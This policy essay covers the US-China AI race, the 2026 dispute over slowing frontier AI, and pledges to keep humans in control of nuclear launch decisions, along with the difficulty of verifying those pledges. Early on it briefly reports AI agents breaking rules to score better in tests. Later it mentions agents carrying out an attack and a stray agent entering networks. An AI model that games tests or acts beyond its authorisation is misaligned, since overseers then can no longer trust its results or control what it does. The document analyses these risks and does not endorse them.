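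They are unsure whether this fear would lead to a preventive attack, because most policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and eliminating a rival's whole programme might be impossible. But they also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A crisis over Taiwan could also turn into war more easily if each side thought the island's chip factories would decide the race. This is a fair account of the possibilities, but it doesn't show that any of them is likely.

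Losing control of AI is the risk they take most seriously, because of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. They cite the 2023 survey of AI experts, in which 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, and the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke rules to do better in tests. Racing would leave less time to solve the alignment problem and make it harder for the two countries to work on it together.

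When agents break the rules of a test, it is good evidence that companies don't fully control their models, but much weaker evidence that superintelligence would escape control altogether. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty, quoting a 2023 review that found it hard to be extremely confident either way, but they think the possible harm is so great that even a small chance of it deserves attention.

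If the United States slowed down but a less careful developer went ahead, this risk would remain. Rendall and colleagues also warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Their most practical suggestion is that any country that learns how to control advanced AI should share the method, as the United States shared information about coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. A country could do this even during a race, because it would not benefit from its rival losing control.

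### The dispute over pace in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of AI companies and governments took up the argument, which had previously been made in scholarly papers. Amodei had already become more cautious than he was in 2024. Semafor reports that in a January essay he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. On 12 September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He still feared that companies like his would leave AI to authoritarian powers if they didn't build it.

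His plan has three stages, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto's commentary on the essay. First, AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic promised to do. American laboratories would then coordinate with those in other democracies. Eventually, there would be some international coordination that included China.

The heads of the main rival laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, backed his proposal, and Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Promising to let outsiders watch is much easier than promising to hold back a better model. Alberto mentions a cynical reading, in which the essay was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Laboratories that are ahead also lose less from a general slowdown than those trying to catch up.

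Trump refused two days later. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) says Trump's instinct was right.

Part of the proposal was aimed at China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and China's use of data centres abroad. The state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve American technological hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. Alberto attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping, but The Straits Times' report attributes it only to the *Global Times*.

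### What each side assumes about China

| Who | What they want | What they assume about China |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A slowdown, with tighter limits on chips for China | It may not slow down, but export controls can hold it back |
| Trump | No slowdown | It is behind, but could win if the United States gave up its lead |
| Alberto | Takes the case for a slowdown seriously but doubts it will happen | It is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger Western dominance |
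| *Global Times* | A full part for China in developing and governing AI | It is the real target of the plan |
| Rendall and colleagues | Cooperation on safety and no race | It isn't racing to superintelligence yet, but could start |

Amodei and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead of China, so they disagree less about China than their public argument suggests. They disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether the American lead is big enough to allow a slowdown. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. His answer is tighter export controls, which might preserve the lead while American laboratories went more slowly. The controls would have to work much better than they have so far, given how many restricted chips have reached China.

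Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He argues that a slightly better model doesn't give a country military domination, especially if its rival has more factories and energy. He also asks how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

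On the model of preventive war, the answer depends on whether China expects American AI to take away its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A slowdown combined with tighter chip controls would slow both the United States and China, but could slow China more. China would then expect its position to worsen, as B does in the example. If it is confident that it could still retaliate, it will complain and build its own chips, since the alternatives are far worse. If it thinks American AI will eventually disarm it, the same controls could make it more willing to take risks.

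The reported parts of the *Global Times* editorial discuss technology, monopolies and who makes the rules, but not nuclear deterrence. This is weak evidence that Beijing sees American AI mainly as a threat to China's economy and status. But a state newspaper is unlikely to admit that the country's missiles might become useless, so the editorial shows little about what Chinese generals fear.

Amodei wants the plan to end in an agreement that includes China, but its chip controls also make that harder to reach. An offer to cooperate from a country that is trying to keep China behind looks to China much as the Baruch Plan looked to the Soviet Union. Amodei could reply that China will negotiate seriously only if it can't win. The nuclear precedent gives this little support, since the superpowers reached their main agreements when neither was safe from the other.

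### Preparing for either outcome

Some RAND analysts want policies that would help whether or not the United States stays ahead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint on both sides, mutual assurances and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

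Resilience addresses the cause of preventive war in Fearon's model. If B can protect its submarines and its command network, it has much less to fear from A's progress and little reason to attack early. Unlike a promise from A, that protection doesn't depend on what A decides next year. A would benefit too, because B is less likely to bomb A's data centres if it feels safe. Yet American leaders would find it hard to tell voters that China's confidence in its own nuclear weapons makes Americans safer.

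Building resilience also takes time, and some measures could frighten a rival. Extra communication links threaten nobody, but a defence against China's AI-guided missiles could also support an American first strike, so Beijing would have to judge whether the United States was preparing to survive an attack or to launch one.

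## What have governments promised about human control, and can it be verified?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, but no treaty requires it. The table lists the main statements, as given in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Date | Who | Key wording | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
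| June 2022 | Britain | "Human political control" at all times, whatever AI its nuclear systems use | Defence AI strategy |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper for a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference |
| October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for the same actions, including decisions to stop using nuclear weapons | Nuclear Posture Review |
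| November 2024 | United States, China | "Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint affirmation at a meeting of the two presidents |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Defence law, section 1638 |
| November 2025 | China | Humans take "the ultimate responsibility", and weapons stay under human control | White paper |
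| February 2026 | India | Decisions "will remain under human control" | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament |
| 2026 | Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Report to a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference |

Only the American law has legal force, and it is a statement of policy about what AI "should not" do. It also covers only how people carry out the president's decisions, not how the president reaches them. A president could drop the wording of the Nuclear Posture Review without asking Congress. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to protect human judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but that Congress had passed neither by late November.

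The joint paper of August 2022 and the Nuclear Posture Review make the broadest commitments, covering both the decision itself and the actions that inform it. If the Soviet Perimeter system worked as Yarynich described, it would probably violate the 2022 wording, because no person took part in the check that gave the officers in the bunker their authority. But it could comply with the 2024 sentence, which covers only the final decision.

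The Pentagon gave up little by making the American commitment. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he suggested the commitment at the White House in mid-2021, defence officials thought it was weird and asked why anyone would let AI make the decision. He thinks the sentence got into the review almost because they had more important things to argue about. This fits Singer's view that leaders find it easy to give up something they never wanted.

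The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026 but left out the words "all actions critical to", promising to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. Read literally, the new wording might require only one person somewhere in the process. But it may just be a shorter version with the same meaning, and the Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation.

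Two broader texts have more supporters. The first, the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, sets voluntary norms for military AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that sixty countries have endorsed it. The Irregular Warfare Center writes that the United States has not rescinded the declaration but seems to pay it little attention. The second, the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit in South Korea, repeats the nuclear wording of August 2022 almost exactly. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it.

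### What the other nuclear powers have said

Russia accepts human control in principle but objects to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because the term has no clear definition in international law. The objection has some merit, since the nuclear powers have not agreed on what any of these terms mean. But Russia's own phrase, "a decisive role", is no more precise, since it could describe the role of a president who makes the decision or of a few officers in a bunker.

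India repeated its position at the United Nations on 19 October 2026, when its delegate Manish Tewari said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (*News India Times' India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). Pakistan supports the principle and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it, but its statement concerns what states should promise and does not describe how its own command system works.

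The Arms Control Association lists no commitment to human control by Israel or North Korea. Israel doesn't officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to explain publicly who controls them. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law isn't evidence that a machine would launch the strike, since "automatic" may mean that officers have standing orders to fire (pre-delegation). But it does suggest that Kim Jong Un wants his enemies to think North Korea would retaliate even if he were killed.

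### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly first voted on AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025, adopting resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, but the resolution is not binding. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not by themselves start a decision to use nuclear weapons. States would report on these policies voluntarily, and only as far as national security allowed.

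Every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Most of them had already promised human control, but the resolution goes further than those promises. It covers the whole command system and invites other countries to discuss how nuclear powers run theirs. A government could sincerely intend to keep the launch decision with a person and still object to those terms.

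Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia both voted no. The American explanation he quotes concerned a second resolution, on military AI in general, which the delegation said could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. In 2024 the United States had supported a similar text, which only Russia and North Korea opposed in committee. A year later the Assembly passed the new version by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Israel and Burundi also voting against it. The United States had therefore changed its position on international rules but not its policy on who decides to launch.

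The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so its members did not turn the separate national statements on AI into a shared commitment. In December, at a meeting of a different treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 members called for complete human control of nuclear arsenals. ETV Bharat reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

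### Washington and Beijing, 2024 to 2026

The United States worked for about two years to get the 2024 statement from China. Pranay Vaddi, who was in the White House at the time, considers it a success that both governments' accounts of the meeting included the same sentence, but adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association, does call it an agreement, one that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch, although the sentence mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

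In September 2026 Trump and Xi went further and set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

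Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (*Anews' Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

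Although the 2026 understanding covers more than the 2024 one, the evidence for it is weaker. In 2024 both governments published the same sentence, while in 2026 an American official described an agreement on television and the Chinese report did not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Bessent probably didn't mean "any military decisions" literally, because seven weeks earlier the Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

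Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, repeating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising to talk about reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) describes the declaration's four points, none of which is about AI in nuclear command. The leaders set no date for the talks, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

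### Approving a launch without controlling it

Suppose that in state B a program merges the data from every sensor and reports an attack with 97 per cent confidence. It compares 40 possible responses, discards 37 and shows the president the other three, all of which are nuclear strikes. A clock on the screen gives her six minutes. She picks the second option and enters her code. (The case is invented.)

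B has kept the promise that Biden and Xi made, because a person made the decision. It may even have kept the stricter 2022 promise. If an officer looked at the 97 per cent figure and pressed "accept", a human was involved in informing the president. But the program selected the evidence and the options, and set the time. The president could have refused, although nothing on the screen showed that she could wait.

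Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that it becomes unclear what human control means when leaders rely on AI's assessments, or when AI has shortened the time available so much that they can't keep up without it. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, makes a similar point in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He worries about human oversight of the plans prepared before a crisis as well as the decision itself. He quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data. The commander didn't say whether that includes nuclear warning.

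Governments have a serious reason not to promise more. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* points out that a president today may have only a few minutes to choose a response, and argues that AI might help the president compare the military and civilian effects of different options more carefully. A ban on such tools would protect the president from bad software but leave the decision just as rushed. The argument is strongest for software that makes restraint easier, for instance by showing that US submarines will survive if the president waits.

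The pledges on nuclear use also don't cover conventional command systems, so a state could keep them all and still increase the risk of an accidental nuclear launch. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* finds that these systems are becoming faster and more connected, and that people may rely too much on automated tools. Kimball writes that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, so a mistake in configuring conventional software could contribute to an accidental nuclear launch.

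### Turning the principle into procedure

*AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in the Arms Control Association's journal in November, argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards if human authority over a launch is to mean anything. The rules in the table illustrate such safeguards for the case above, though the last one draws on a published proposal. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former American nuclear planner calls for dual control and records that investigators can check.

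| What software could determine | A rule that would leave it to people | What the rule would cost |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Officers see the data from each sensor separately, beside the software's assessment | More trained staff, and a slower assessment |
| The options | People write the list in advance, and waiting is always on it | The list may not suit the crisis |
| The time allowed | Software may estimate when missiles will land but may not set a deadline for the decision | The president may decide too late to use the silo-based missiles |
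| The order | Two named people have to act, and the system records what each of them saw | A second person could block a lawful order |

None of the commitments in the first table is this specific. The rule about evidence would probably do the most good, because it preserves the practice of comparing sensors, which ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. It would also take fairly little to implement, since the separate data already exist.

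### Why outsiders can't check

A government could adopt all these rules and still be unable to prove that it had, because software is much harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, which take years to build and are difficult to move in secret. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026, relied on such counts.

The first problem is secrecy. B would be foolish to hand over its warning software, because a rival could look for ways to fool it or break into it. Even if B did show its code, inspectors couldn't be sure that B was running the same version elsewhere or would still be running it the next day. If the software used machine learning, they also couldn't predict its behaviour just by reading the code. They would have to test it on simulated attacks, and they would then learn which attacks it misses.

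Timing is a harder problem, because a state would most want to remove human checks in a crisis. Suppose B's system requires an officer's confirmation in peacetime, but a hidden setting removes this step when the country goes on high alert. Inspectors could visit 20 times a year and find the confirmation step working every time. Perimeter would have posed the same problem, because it was meant to be switched on only in a crisis.

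A government might also make a false statement about human control in good faith, because it can be wrong about its own forces. The Defense Department reportedly went about 15 years without knowing that Strategic Air Command had set its lock codes to zeros.

Physical safeguards are easier to check. B could build its launch system to work only when two people turn keys on a circuit with no connection to any computer, and let inspectors trace the wiring. The inspection would provide good evidence against automated launch, at least at the sites they visited, but it would not reveal what the two people had seen on their screens before they turned the keys. The former planner quoted by Townhall accepts that nobody can inspect every line of code, and wants treaties to focus on things outsiders can observe, such as computing capacity, military deployments and forbidden missions.

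### Measures that don't depend on inspecting software

Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent fail-safe reviews. Any state could start one now without a rival's agreement. She thinks AI undermines some assumptions of earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A review could find the hidden setting in B's system, or an update that had made its software ignore weak signals. But officials may not want a report that lists their mistakes, and a leaked one would help an enemy. An autocrat may not want independent reviewers examining his command system. Rivals would also get little reassurance from a review they couldn't read.

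States could instead agree to ban particular uses of AI, and the former planner suggests two relevant bans. The first, on letting AI authorise a strategic attack, addresses automated launch, and most governments would lose nothing by accepting it. The second, on AI-directed strikes against nuclear command and warning systems, addresses the danger that a conventional war will become nuclear by mistake. It would be harder to accept, because many radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and an air force that spared them all would put its own pilots at risk. It would also be hard to enforce, because when B loses a radar, it can't tell whether software or an officer chose the target. A ban on all attacks against nuclear warning systems would be easier to monitor, but it would restrict the attacker even more.

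Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Armed forces would share information about where they deploy systems that use machine learning. The agreement would address accidents early in a crisis. If one of A's uncrewed boats rams a patrol ship near the disputed island, B is less likely to treat it as an attack if it already knows that A has such boats there and what they do when they lose contact. A might refuse to share this information because it could also help B avoid or provoke the boats. B might refuse the agreement if it thought the rules would make it safer for A to operate near B's coast. Horowitz thinks the United States and China could build on their existing talks about incidents at sea.

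The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is meant for AI incidents that have already happened. It could prevent one country from blaming the other's government for something a criminal or a stray AI agent did. But the caller has to know what happened, and OpenAI took a week to trace an attack to its own agents. A government might also hesitate to report that its software had entered a rival's network, since the call would reveal that it could get in. The rival would have to consider whether the call was a lie to gain time. Still, a channel requires very little, and an unconvincing call would leave the two sides roughly where they were.

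Taking nuclear weapons off high alert, known as de-alerting, would address both false alarms and excessive trust in machines by giving leaders time to check the software's report before acting on it. India wants states to do this and has promoted a UN resolution on the subject since 1998. A state could, for example, store a necessary part of each missile in another building, so that a launch would take hours. Inspectors could check this more easily than software. The main objection is that in a crisis each side would have a reason to put its missiles back on alert first, which the other might see as preparation for an attack.

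Whether a state can safely accept the delay depends on its second-strike capability. In the island example, B would have 120 warheads left after A's first strike even if it fired nothing on warning, so it could safely make its silo-based missiles slower to launch. If A could find nine in ten of B's submarines, B would have only 30 warheads left and would probably want to keep those missiles ready to launch quickly. So the states most likely to refuse more decision time are those whose leaders would have the least time to recognise a false alarm.
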